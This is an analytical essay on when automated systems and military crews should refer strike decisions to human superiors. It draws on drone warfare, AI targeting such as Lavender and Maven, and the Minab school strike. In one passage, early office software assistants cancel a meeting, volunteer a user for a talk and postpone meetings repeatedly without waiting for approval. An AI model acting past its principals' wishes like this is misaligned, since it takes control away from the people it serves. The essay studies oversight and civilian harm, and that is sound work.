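Extra time helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high. It makes no difference if the person never answers or would have answered quickly anyway. A drone crew might gain time by bringing in a second aircraft to follow the car through the city. Suppose this raises the share of timely answers from 50 to 80 percent. At 80 percent certainty, it adds 0.16 to the value of referral if the default is to hold, and 0.52 if the default is to fire. The second aircraft adds more when the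 default is to fire because it keeps more strikes from being decided by a bad default.

### What the office assistants did

Scerri and colleagues tried these ideas on their own research group in California, giving its members software assistants that rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch. An early version learned from examples when to ask its user, then waited indefinitely for the answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers added a five-minute time-out, after which the assistant acted on its own. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied. Another volunteered its user for a talk he did not want to give. A third postponed a meeting nearly 50 times, five minutes at a time.

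The time-out worked well when the assistant's judgment was nearly as good as the user's and badly when the user's was much better. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the calculated value was 14.8 for acting alone, 41.9 for asking and then acting, and −277 for asking and waiting forever. For a large meeting at which an absent user would mostly listen, asking first had no more value than acting alone.

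The replacement version planned ahead and chose a strategy for each situation. Around ten people used it from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of those changes without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that the assistants never repeated the first version's serious mistakes, although they sometimes asked a few minutes earlier than necessary. Some users began arriving early in case their assistant decided they were late.

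This is the designers' own account of a system they used every day, with no comparison group. Its lesson about fixed time-outs still applies to weapons. If headquarters answers in ten seconds on a quiet morning and ten minutes during an offensive, no single waiting time will suit both. The reported success applies less well, because a cancelled meeting, unlike a strike, can be reversed, and because the model assumed that users' answers were always right, which amounts to setting s at 1 and f at 0.

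### Later work on limited time and attention

*Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) presented initial results from many drones working with a few people. The software moved among the group until it got a decision from a person or made one itself.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied when to refer social media posts for human review if posts must queue and nobody views them after a certain period. Their program estimates the harm of deciding a post without review and multiplies it by how long the post will stay in view. It refers the post only if the weighted result exceeds the delay this would cause other posts, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, this method did substantially better than methods that ignored the queue.

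The calculation would have to change for a weapon. A post that people will read for only an hour can do little harm, so a moderator has little reason to review it. But a target in view for only a minute may be as valuable as one that stays all day, and may have as many people beside it. The short window makes a timely answer less likely without reducing the stakes. Lykouris and Weng also assume that the human reviewer judges correctly.

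*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers programs that can look for missing information themselves while a question waits for a busy person. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that a drone could see a car's passengers at all and that, if it could, each pass would have a 50 percent chance of revealing them. The first pass has a 25 percent chance of success. That chance drops to 17 percent after one failure and 10 percent after two.

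A program that has other useful work can do better by asking early and withdrawing the question if it finds the answer first. The person answering shouldn't rank questions one by one, because the best order depends on everything in the queue. Wang and colleagues' method reduced penalties by 18 to 31 percent on average in synthetic tests, compared with three common rules for when to ask. But in their model, delay adds a steady penalty per period and questions never expire. Asking early still seems sound for a drone crew. The crew can send its question about the passengers as soon as it has doubts, keep watching, and cancel the referral if somebody steps out of the car.

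*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a timely handover is more valuable when mistakes can't be undone. It also distinguishes handing over a decision from asking a question while keeping control. The rule at the start of this section covers only the handover. A crew that asks another aircraft whether the road is clear gets a new value of p and may not need a ruling.

Ordinary software has no settled rule for what should happen when the person does not answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) examines programs that let AI agents use a computer and ask a person before risky steps. Four of the five it tested wait without a limit. That is safe when the step is deleting a file, which can be done tomorrow. A weapon that waits without a limit in effect holds fire once the target has gone, but there is an added danger that the approval will arrive later, when the scene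 has changed. The paper recommends that stopping an agent should also cancel its open requests, so that the program refuses a late approval. A strike request needs to be cancelled in the same way when its window closes.

### Lives and military advantage have no common scale

All these results depend on a number for the harm of a wrongful strike relative to the good of a justified one. The rule cannot supply that number, so someone has to choose it, as with the penalties used to set a referral threshold. Results given to several decimal places are still no more reliable than that choice.

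The commander can find out how much the decision depends on the ratio of how bad a wrongful strike is to how good a justified one is. With a timely answer and the other values as before, referral is better than both firing and holding whenever that ratio is between 0.44 and 36. Two officers could therefore differ eightyfold about the ratio and still agree to refer. If half the answers are late and the default is to hold, the range narrows to between 2.3 and 36. If every answer is on time but civilians have a 5 percent chance of arriving unseen, the upper limit falls to about 12. An officer who puts the ratio at 20 should then hold fire and one who puts it at 10 should refer, and more arithmetic won't settle their disagreement because it is about values.

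The rule can also show when a commander's decisions are inconsistent. A commander who fires without asking when 80 percent certain is treating a wrongful strike as less than four times as bad as a justified one is good. If the same commander holds fire at 95 percent in a similar case with nobody to ask, he or she is treating it as more than 19 times as bad. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as more people near the second target, but the commander should be able to name it.

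The rule of proportionality allows military gain to be weighed against civilian harm, but someone may hold that no gain can offset a wrongful civilian death. C is then infinite in the formula, and the answer is to hold fire whenever there is any doubt, because even a good reviewer sometimes approves a wrongful strike.

A single value for C also gives killing one passenger the same weight as killing a busload of children. At a ratio of 100 instead of 10, a timely referral in the first example is worth −1.28, and the crew should hold. The rule is best justified when the doubt concerns a fact, such as who is in the car or whether the road is clear, and much less so when commanders agree on the facts and disagree only about whether the deaths are excessive.

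## Approval by higher command and its effect on civilian deaths

Whether an operator should ask a superior depends partly on how many wrongful strikes the superior would stop. Tests on recorded cases can give only a rough answer, but there is also evidence from wars in which armed forces changed their approval rules. If civilian deaths fell when more strikes needed a superior's consent and rose when fewer did, that would suggest that referral prevents some deaths. However, commanders who tighten approval usually change several other things as well, which makes the effect of approval hard to isolate.

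### Afghanistan from 2009

The US estimated that at least 26 civilians died in an incident at Bala Balouk, Afghanistan, in May 2009. General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force there, believed that civilian deaths were undermining the whole mission. CNA (2018), a US research organization that studies military operations, reports that under him planners began to look for risks to civilians before an operation and to prepare alternatives, such as posting snipers in advance so that troops would need less artillery or bombing. Intelligence staff watched an area to learn what people there normally did (its "pattern of life"), so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake ordinary activity for a threat. Troops also received new guidance and training.

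According to CNA, the force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent harm to its missions or increase in its own casualties, and in some settings its missions became more effective. CNA cites a 2013 study by Larry Lewis for this. CNA's paper gives no yearly figures, so it does not show how far civilian casualties fell or whether the troops were also fighting less.

CNA argues that the changes moved important work to an earlier stage and left troops with fewer decisions to make under immediate pressure. It does not credit referral with the improvement. A pattern-of-life check would help a sergeant deciding alone as much as a general reviewing the sergeant's request.

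In 2005, at President Hamid Karzai's request, the coalition adopted the "Karzai 12" rules for approving operations. These rules were the change that most resembled referral, and CNA considers them a failure. Neither they nor a 2007 tactical directive reduced high-profile incidents. This is weak evidence against referral, because an approval rule could prevent many small mistakes without preventing the few that become high-profile incidents.

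The evidence for the 2009 changes has a similar weakness. It comes from comparing two periods in the same country, so a change in where or how often the troops fought could have produced the same fall in civilian deaths. McChrystal also acted after an especially bad incident, and deaths often fall after a peak even without a change in policy.

### "Near certainty" in Pakistan

In May 2013 President Obama announced a stricter standard for drone strikes outside declared war zones, in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen. Officials had to be nearly certain that they had identified the target and that no civilians would be harmed. The earlier standard, "reasonable certainty", had allowed for some civilian casualties. The new procedure also involved more referral, including legal review and final approval by senior policy officials.

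Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, estimated how this affected civilian deaths in Pakistan. They used strike records that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism compiled from news reports and official statements. Former officials told them that the government had applied the standard well before the speech, so they set its starting date at July 2011. Their death counts are midpoints between the lowest and highest estimates.

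| | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 167 |
| Civilian deaths | 607 | 90 |
| Strikes per month | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths per month | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The fall does not depend on using midpoints, because even the lowest estimates for the earlier period average 7.7 civilian deaths a month, while the highest for the later period average 2.8. If each strike had stayed as deadly as before, the later strikes would have killed about 7.3 civilians a month. Fewer strikes therefore account for about 4.6 of the monthly fall of 10.2 deaths, and fewer deaths per strike account for the rest.

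Deaths might have been falling anyway, so Raman and colleagues used regression discontinuity. This method fits one trend line to the months before a date and another to the months after it, then measures the gap between the lines at that date. If nothing else changed suddenly at the same time, the gap is the policy's effect. They estimated a drop of about 12 civilian deaths a month, or 2 per strike. They found no sudden change in the number of strikes, in combatant deaths or in the weather, which counts against some other explanations. They also calculated in a simulation that the policy had saved 320 civilians, assuming strikes would otherwise have remained as deadly as Obama's earlier ones.

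The estimate is less secure than it looks, mainly because of the date. Raman and colleagues chose July 2011 partly from interviews and partly by searching the death figures for a break in the trend. Even random numbers will show a fall if you search for the largest one, and ordinary significance tests don't account for the search. Their search put the break between May and August 2011. US forces killed bin Laden in Pakistan that May, so the policy may not have been the only change.

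The result is also statistically fragile. In the most cautious of the paper's three calculations, a drop as large as the monthly one would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time, and one as large as the drop per strike about 10 percent. Researchers usually want less than 5 percent. When the comparison covers 48 months on each side of the date instead of 22, the monthly drop shrinks to 8.5 deaths, and a drop that large would appear by chance 14 percent of the time. The paper's text also gives 351 strikes, while the counts in its table add up to 430.

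Raman and colleagues found no sudden drop in civilian deaths when they analysed individual strikes instead of monthly totals. Officials approve strikes one at a time, so an effect of approval should appear in the analysis of individual strikes. The average strike killed fewer civilians after July 2011, but a gradual decline would also produce that difference. Drones and their sensors were improving. The United States had also killed many of the most dangerous leaders by then, which could have left targets for whom officials were less willing to risk civilian lives.

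Even if the policy caused the whole drop, the study could not show how much of it came from seeking superiors' approval. Before the change, drone crews could attack people for behaviour that looked suspicious, such as young men exercising at an apparent training camp. Afterwards, staff had to positively identify the target and give more weight to the collateral damage estimate. Crews who followed those rules might have spared many of the same civilians without higher approval.

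### Iraq and Syria

In the war against Islamic State, authority to approve risky strikes moved down the chain of command, and from autumn 2015 General MacFarland approved more of them himself. If referral to higher command saves lives, this delegation should have increased civilian deaths. But deaths in 2016 and 2017 are a poor test of this, because the coalition was by then attacking fighters inside large cities, which would probably have killed more civilians even under the old rules.

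The general who approved the west Mosul bombing of March 2017 did not know that civilians were there, and a more senior officer with the same reports would probably have approved it too. But if the decision had gone to Central Command, the person deciding might have seen the command's conflicting information about the risk to civilians, though only if the staff had connected that information to that building.

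CNA says that from the first day of the campaign against Islamic State, the US military used the refinements it had developed in Afghanistan. Better planning may therefore have reduced deaths while urban fighting and looser approval increased them, and a total for the year doesn't show the size of each effect.

### Deliberate and dynamic strikes

Armed forces also review some strikes much more thoroughly than others within the same war. In *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, Huntley (2022) draws on his work advising special operations task forces as a Navy lawyer between 2006 and 2016. For a deliberate strike, a board of planners, intelligence analysts, weapons specialists and lawyers may study the target for weeks or months before a commander approves the strike. For a dynamic strike, a strike cell with most of the same kinds of experts does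 this in hours or minutes. The cell asks the same legal questions but can use only the intelligence and weapons available at that moment.

Huntley writes that, according to several reviews, mistakes that kill civilians are more likely in dynamic strikes than in deliberate ones. The two kinds of strike differ in their targets as well as in how long they are reviewed. A deliberate strike is often aimed at a military base or another clearly military object that will still be there next week, while a dynamic strike may be aimed at a man in ordinary clothes on a busy street. Mistakes would therefore probably be more common in dynamic strikes even if both kinds were reviewed for the same length of time.

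Huntley says that the great majority of US targeting over the previous twenty years was dynamic. Dynamic strikes would therefore account for most civilian deaths even if each carried the same risk as a deliberate strike. Measuring the effect of the extra review would require comparing civilian deaths per strike for similar targets.

Weeks of review also do little to protect a school bus that drives through the target area. Huntley notes that the formal collateral damage estimate is not designed to account for civilians who pass through unexpectedly, or for secondary explosions.

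### Self-defence as a way round approval

US troops may respond immediately to an attack or to "hostile intent", meaning signs that an attack is imminent. Huntley explains that a self-defence strike often needs no formal collateral damage estimate, though specially trained personnel on the ground may make a rougher one. The highest-ranking person on the ground may also be allowed to call in a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval. The law still requires proportionality and feasible precautions, but fewer people check whether the strike meets those requirements.

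These exceptions make sense when soldiers are under fire, but they also give a unit that wants a quick strike a reason to call it self-defence. The New York Times reported that special operations personnel in strike cells mislabelled strikes as self-defence to avoid the restrictions on offensive ones. A former officer told the paper that his task force interpreted the rules broadly. The paper wrote that even a car driving miles from friendly forces could sometimes be a target under the task force's definition of hostile intent.

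Huntley replies that, in his experience, the car alone would not have been enough. The staff would have asked whether an intercepted conversation showed that the passengers were on their way to an attack, or whether the car had just left a known bomb factory. He also warns against treating a large number of self-defence strikes as suspicious in itself, because more American troops will come under attack if more of them accompany partner forces into battle. His account is useful evidence of how a careful cell worked, but not of what the units in the Times's articles did.

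The legal scholar Margulies takes the allegations more seriously in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*. He writes that several reliable sources suggest that high-volume targeting units in Syria regularly stretched self-defence too far. The rules of engagement may require a senior officer's approval for an attack expected to kill more than one civilian, and he explains that units have an incentive to claim self-defence because it removes both the limit and the wait for approval. In some cases, units practised what another scholar calls "baited self-defence", drawing insurgents out to attack them under the looser rules.

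Neither Margulies nor the Times can say how common this was. Margulies points out that the newspaper collected strikes that appeared to have gone wrong but did not count all US strikes.

Self-defence claims can also be mistaken when nobody is trying to avoid a review. In May 2011, soldiers at an outpost in Kunar, Afghanistan, that had been attacked every day for the previous week mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for fighters. CNA reports that their commander approved an attack in self-defence, which killed one girl and wounded four. The girls were 6 to 17 years old. Treating the attack as self-defence allowed the quickest decision but left the least time to discover the mistake.

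US forces can also strike to defend a partner force. The president or the defence secretary must first authorize such strikes, but can delegate this authority to lower commanders. Huntley reports that several reviews found these strikes especially dangerous for civilians in Syria, where there were often no Americans present to check the partner force's reports. Although the permission came from the highest level of government, it covered a whole category of strikes in advance, so granting it did not involve reviewing the location of each strike.

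A slow referral rule can therefore move strikes into a category that gets less review than before. As an invented example, suppose a force carries out 100 risky strikes a month, and 10 percent are wrongful when local commanders approve them. A new rule sends every strike to headquarters, whose review reduces the wrongful share to 4 percent. But 15 percent of self-defence strikes are wrongful, because hardly anyone reviews them.

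| Strikes relabelled as self-defence | Wrongful referred strikes | Wrongful self-defence strikes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 9.0 | 10.6 |

Once units relabel more than about 55 of the 100 strikes as self-defence, more civilians are at risk than before the rule. Headquarters might not notice, because still only 4 percent of the strikes it reviews turn out to be wrongful. To detect the increased risk, it would have to examine the self-defence strikes too. Faster decisions would also help, because units have less reason to avoid asking if they expect to wait one minute rather than twenty.

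### Commanders' objections

The most common objection to referral is that targets escape while officers wait for permission. Huntley's description of the war against Islamic State lends this some support, because the enemy had no established bases or clearly marked equipment and attacked from civilian buildings. CNA answers that the changes in Afghanistan did not appear to hinder missions. But those changes consisted mainly of better preparation, so they provide little evidence of what happens when a crew has to wait for an answer.

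Lushenko, Raman and Kreps go further in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, saying that for US counterterrorism drone strikes "no such trade-off exists" between protecting civilians and military necessity. They accept that declared war zones may involve difficult trade-offs. Their data cannot fully support the first claim, because a record of strikes leaves out those that officials refused or approved too late, which would show any military harm from requiring approval. By their figures, combatant deaths in Pakistan fell from about 32 a month before July 2011 to about 17 afterwards, but they found no sudden drop at that date, and there may simply have been fewer targets.

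Commanders also fear that restrictions endanger their own troops, and sources conflict on whether they do. CNA reports no apparent increase in friendly casualties after 2009. Raman and colleagues, citing a 2017 article by Felter and Shapiro, write that McChrystal's emphasis on "courageous restraint" saved civilians but led to more American casualties. Both could be right if planning protected everybody while restraint under fire put soldiers in more danger. Referral most likely adds to that danger, because troops under fire have to wait for an answer.

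The philosopher Michael Walzer replies that commanders must put soldiers at risk before they kill civilians. This accepts more danger to soldiers, so it will not persuade a commander who gives soldiers' lives more weight. A more practical reply is that wrongful strikes also endanger troops. Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the Pentagon's inspector general that civilian casualties can increase local resistance and prolong a conflict. Avoiding those effects does little for a crew that needs help in the next five minutes, which is a good reason to keep a real self-defence exception.

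The third objection is that distant superiors know less than the people at the scene. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Trained imagery analysts studied the video from another location but had no direct link to the ground force, which had to decide whether to attack. The crew relayed the analysts' observations, often in more threatening terms. The ground force never learned that the analysts had reported children. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, and CNA puts the civilian casualties at 23. There was plenty of time for review, but each person who relayed information could change or omit parts of it.

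A distant headquarters can have a better view than the strike cell. Before a strike at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, the cell used standard-definition video, while Central Command's operations centre in Qatar had live high-definition video of the site. According to the Times reporting that Margulies cites, the sharper video showed a few armed men near a large group of women and children. The general who later reviewed the strike found no violation of the law of war and disputed some of the newspaper's claims, but accepted that the cell had relied on data that were not fully accurate. If the newspaper is right about the video, a quick check with Qatar could have been worth the delay.

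Reviewers can also follow the case before anyone asks them to decide. Huntley says a military lawyer must attend the planning meetings and sit on the operations floor, because nobody can learn enough about the mission, the weapon and the intelligence in the moments before a strike. The same advice applies to a commander who may receive a referral. Margulies adds that a senior officer can suggest a smaller weapon or another method of attack.

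### The US civilian-harm programme

In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. The plan aimed to give decision-makers better information, and it called for measures against cognitive bias and for red teams to challenge the staff's assumptions about a target. The Army also set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises commands and collects lessons from past incidents.

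One of the plan's actions concerned standard terms for how certain staff are. A reviewer of a referred strike who reads that a car "probably" carries an enemy commander needs to know what the analyst means by "probably". The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Joint Staff's work on these terms might not achieve what the plan intended, but the Joint Staff disagreed.

The inspector general's evaluation, published in May 2026, found that the department had made real progress by February 2025. The main text lists seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partly complete, but an appendix lists six as mostly complete and five as partly complete. By the end of September 2025, the department had not fully completed any of them.

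Some of the delay began before the programme lost support. Commands struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee of senior officials that ran the programme did not say which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan appeared. The committee tracked progress with a tool in which offices entered their own results, and a Pentagon official called the data incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had checked what the commands reported, but the evaluators could not confirm this because they could not get access to the tool.

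In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed abolishing the centre or cutting it sharply. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work had stopped. The steering committee had met seven times by December 2024 and had not met again by September 2025. The Army ended funding for a data platform, due to start in October 2025, that would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard form. An official at one regional command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025.

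The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had about 40 staff in January 2025 and then lost roughly two thirds of them, according to its annual report (2026). Just Security explains that the centre still exists because Congress required it by law. Wes Bryant, who led its assessments of civilian harm until he lost his job in the cuts, told The Intercept (2026) that it now has "little to no influence" on operations. The Pentagon's policy chief told the inspector general that the department was complying with the law because the centre still had full-time staff. He rejected a recommendation to draw up a plan for meeting the legal requirements.

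Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the US military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the reaction may lead to a partial restoration of the programme. The deaths alone do not show that the cuts caused them, because the United States has also fought a war with Iran in that time, and more strikes would probably have killed more civilians even without the cuts. The stronger evidence of damage is that reviewers have lost people and tools meant to help them recognize a bad strike.

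The Pentagon has also made it harder to find out whether such measures work. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department set goals and measure the plan's effects, but the department did not agree. A year later the Army stopped funding the platform that would have stored much of the necessary data.

Of the changes in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Iraq, only the one in Pakistan has an estimate designed to show cause and effect, and that estimate covers the combined effect of several measures. A force with good records could isolate the effect of referral by using a numerical limit on expected civilian deaths. If commanders need a superior's approval when the estimate is above five, strikes with estimates of five and six should be similar except that only those with estimates of six are referred. Analysts could compare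 how many strikes in each group went ahead, how many civilians died and how many targets escaped. They would have to check whether staff were deliberately lowering estimates from six to five, and include self-defence strikes, which may have no formal estimate.

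## Review time when software supplies the targets

A decision-support system leaves the approval with a person but can supply targets faster than people can examine them. According to Michael Kurilla, a retired general who headed Central Command, the pace of US operations in Afghanistan around 2010 depended partly on how quickly staff could gather and analyse data about possible targets. The command later built a system that could handle more than a thousand targets a day, he said, as Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Software has not increased the number of people who must review and approve those targets.

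### Minutes per target

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to a Washington Post count in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). That is one target every 86 seconds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a total of 5,500 by 11 March, or about 460 a day.

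The time available for each review also depends on how many reviewers there are and how early they get the list. The table assumes 1,000 targets and reviewers who work ten hours a day on nothing else, with one person examining each target. These staffing figures are invented.

| Reviewers | List arrives one day ahead | List arrives three weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds each | 12.6 minutes each |
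| 10 | 6 minutes each | 2 hours 6 minutes each |

The opening strikes on Iran came from lists that staff had drawn up beforehand, so the reviewers probably had far more than 86 seconds per target. But hundreds of new locations went onto those lists in the weeks before the attack, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Staff also have to check the records of sites that commanders decide not to strike.

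The one-day column is a better guide to dynamic strikes, where the target appears during the fighting. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* describes some military planners' aim of sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe within an hour. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each object, and a team of 20 sharing the work would have 72 seconds. Both figures assume that objects arrive evenly and nobody takes a break. By the queue formula, a team with no spare capacity falls further and further behind.

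A force that cannot add reviewers or strike fewer targets can still keep up by shortening the review. One officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 1,000 in about five and a half hours.

### Lavender and the bombing of homes in Gaza

An Israeli intelligence officer gave that figure of 20 seconds to the journalist Yuval Abraham. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) drew on interviews with six such officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The Lavender program marked people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham told Democracy Now! that its list included as many as 37,000 people.

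Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence. The officer who spoke of 20 seconds used the time to make sure the person was male, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). Common Dreams reported that another source told Abraham a human had to verify the target for "just a few seconds".

Checking that a target is male can catch a woman whom the program listed by mistake, but not a male civilian. The Conversation gives the alleged error rate as 10 percent. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would be there by mistake. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could finish the list in 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days, and would approve almost every male civilian on it. At ten minutes each, the list would take ten officers two months. The longer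 review would help only if the officers used the time to examine the intelligence behind each listing.

The army also limited how many civilians a strike could kill. In the first weeks of the war, according to Abraham's sources, it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender marked. On several occasions it authorized more than 100 for a senior commander. According to Peter Gersten, the American limit for a low-level commander was usually zero. Under a limit of 15, an officer who expects a strike on a house to kill a family of eight doesn't need anyone else's approval.

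A second program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a listed person came home, often to his family. Abraham's sources said that a long time sometimes passed between the alert and the bombing, and that in some cases the man had left by then and the bomb killed his family but not him. In the school bus example, delay is dangerous because civilians may arrive. Here the civilians were already in the house and the target could leave, so delay could remove the military advantage without changing the expected civilian harm. Checking quickly, just before releasing the bomb, that the man was still there would have addressed this, however long the original review took.

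The Israeli military disputes much of this account. According to The Conversation, it says that analysts must examine each target independently, and it rejects the allegation about killing people in their homes. Such a rule doesn't rule out officers spending only 20 seconds on the examination, so the military's description of its rules and the allegation about review times could both be accurate. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and one officer's usual time is not an average for the army. If the military's computers recorded when officers opened and approved each file, publishing those records could settle how long the reviews took.

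### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The main US targeting software in the war with Iran was the Maven Smart System, which the technology company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. It shows satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. It also runs Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

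Accounts of what Claude does in Maven vary. Military Times reports that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Lyngaas's sources say it sifts data to flag potential targets. But a New York Times report in the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, states that Claude does not directly create targets. All three could be right if Claude sorts and describes candidates that come from elsewhere in the system. It is also unclear how many of the first day's strikes began with the software. Military Times attributes hundreds of strike coordinates to it, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets.

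The drafted justification could affect review even if Claude never picks a target. A reviewer who receives a finished legal argument for striking has to look for reasons against it, usually in a hurry. In the automation-bias experiments, people often gave up correct answers after a machine merely disagreed with them. None of those experiments tested a written legal argument. Such an argument might be more persuasive, or it might help a careful lawyer by setting out claims to check.

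Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said AI helped staff process vast amounts of information quickly, while humans kept the final say over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

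The published evidence does not contradict Hegseth, but his statement leaves open how much the humans examine. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during an attack on an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base less than 100 yards away. Precision weapons also appear to have struck other buildings in the complex, including a clinic, according to satellite images described by The Public's Radio.

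The number of deaths is disputed. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Amnesty International counted 156 people, 120 of them children. The local prosecutor gave the same figures, so Amnesty's count may not be independent. A September report on the Pentagon's investigation put the number of children at 123. Other news reports give totals between 165 and about 180. Some of the confusion may arise because Military Times gives 168 as the minimum for everyone killed, while Iranian state media gives it for the children alone.

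The school building had once been part of the military base. Between 2013 and 2016, someone fenced it off from the base and removed the watchtowers. The school gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Just Security reports that these changes were all visible in publicly available satellite images by February 2026. The school had also had an online presence for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as military, and Central Command officers reportedly used that data to set the coordinates without checking current images.

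The building was in the same place but its use had changed, and a database of locations does not record such a change unless somebody updates it. Before the war, staff updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified, according to CNN reporting cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). They had apparently assumed that fixed sites change little.

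#### Two doubts that did not stop the strike

If nobody doubts a target, nobody refers it, however much time there is. Early reports suggested that this was the case at Minab. Later reports describe two doubts, but neither led anyone to look at the building again before the strike.

An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in an intelligence tool. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The military had almost seven years to act on the analyst's note, so a lack of time on the day of the strike cannot explain why nobody did.

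The other doubt was about the age of the intelligence. Three people told CNN that commanders set aside alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software warning that records needed rechecking. Two of them said the reason was "expediency", Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A Bulgarian account of CNN's findings, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, adds that a senior officer had to approve a target flagged this way before it could go on the strike list.

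If these accounts are right, the military did have a form of human referral. The software flagged the record as old, and the strike went to a senior reviewer, who approved it. But a commander of any rank would have needed a recent image, and an analyst to look at it, to know what the building was being used for. If a senior officer can clear the alert by signing off without a recent image, the officer is deciding how much risk to tolerate without establishing the facts.

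The alerts may also have been too common to attract much attention, because much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 of the first 1,000 targets carried a warning and that an analyst needed half an hour to check each one. Ten analysts working ten hours a day would finish the 250 hours of work in two and a half days. Even if the true workload was several times larger, the staff could have completed it in the weeks before the war.

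Waiting would also have been less risky than with the fleeing car, which could have driven into a city, because the buildings would stay where they were. The commanders had a reason to hit many sites at once, because surprise is greatest at the start of a war. But they could have left the unverified buildings out of the first wave and still attacked the rest of the base.

The Pentagon also has an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command used it. The command had also cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, according to Aydogan, though Straight Arrow News reports that it later refilled a few posts. The team would not necessarily have reviewed every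 target, but its job included looking for civilians the targeting staff had missed.

#### What the investigation found

Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. A third stage, in which analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July, according to Cohen. A US official told him that an independent investigation was meant to replace it. The officer who led that investigation submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. The official said the command needed to investigate further because the failures went back years.

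The Associated Press (2026) noted that the government had still not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the strike. The Pentagon has not published the report, so its findings are known only from officials who spoke to journalists. Bloomberg's account, published in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, lists faulty intelligence, old images, cuts in civilian-protection staff and heavy dependence on AI. Officials also told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalize the targets.

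In a non-binding report, a fact-finding mission backed by the United Nations found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people.

#### Whether AI contributed

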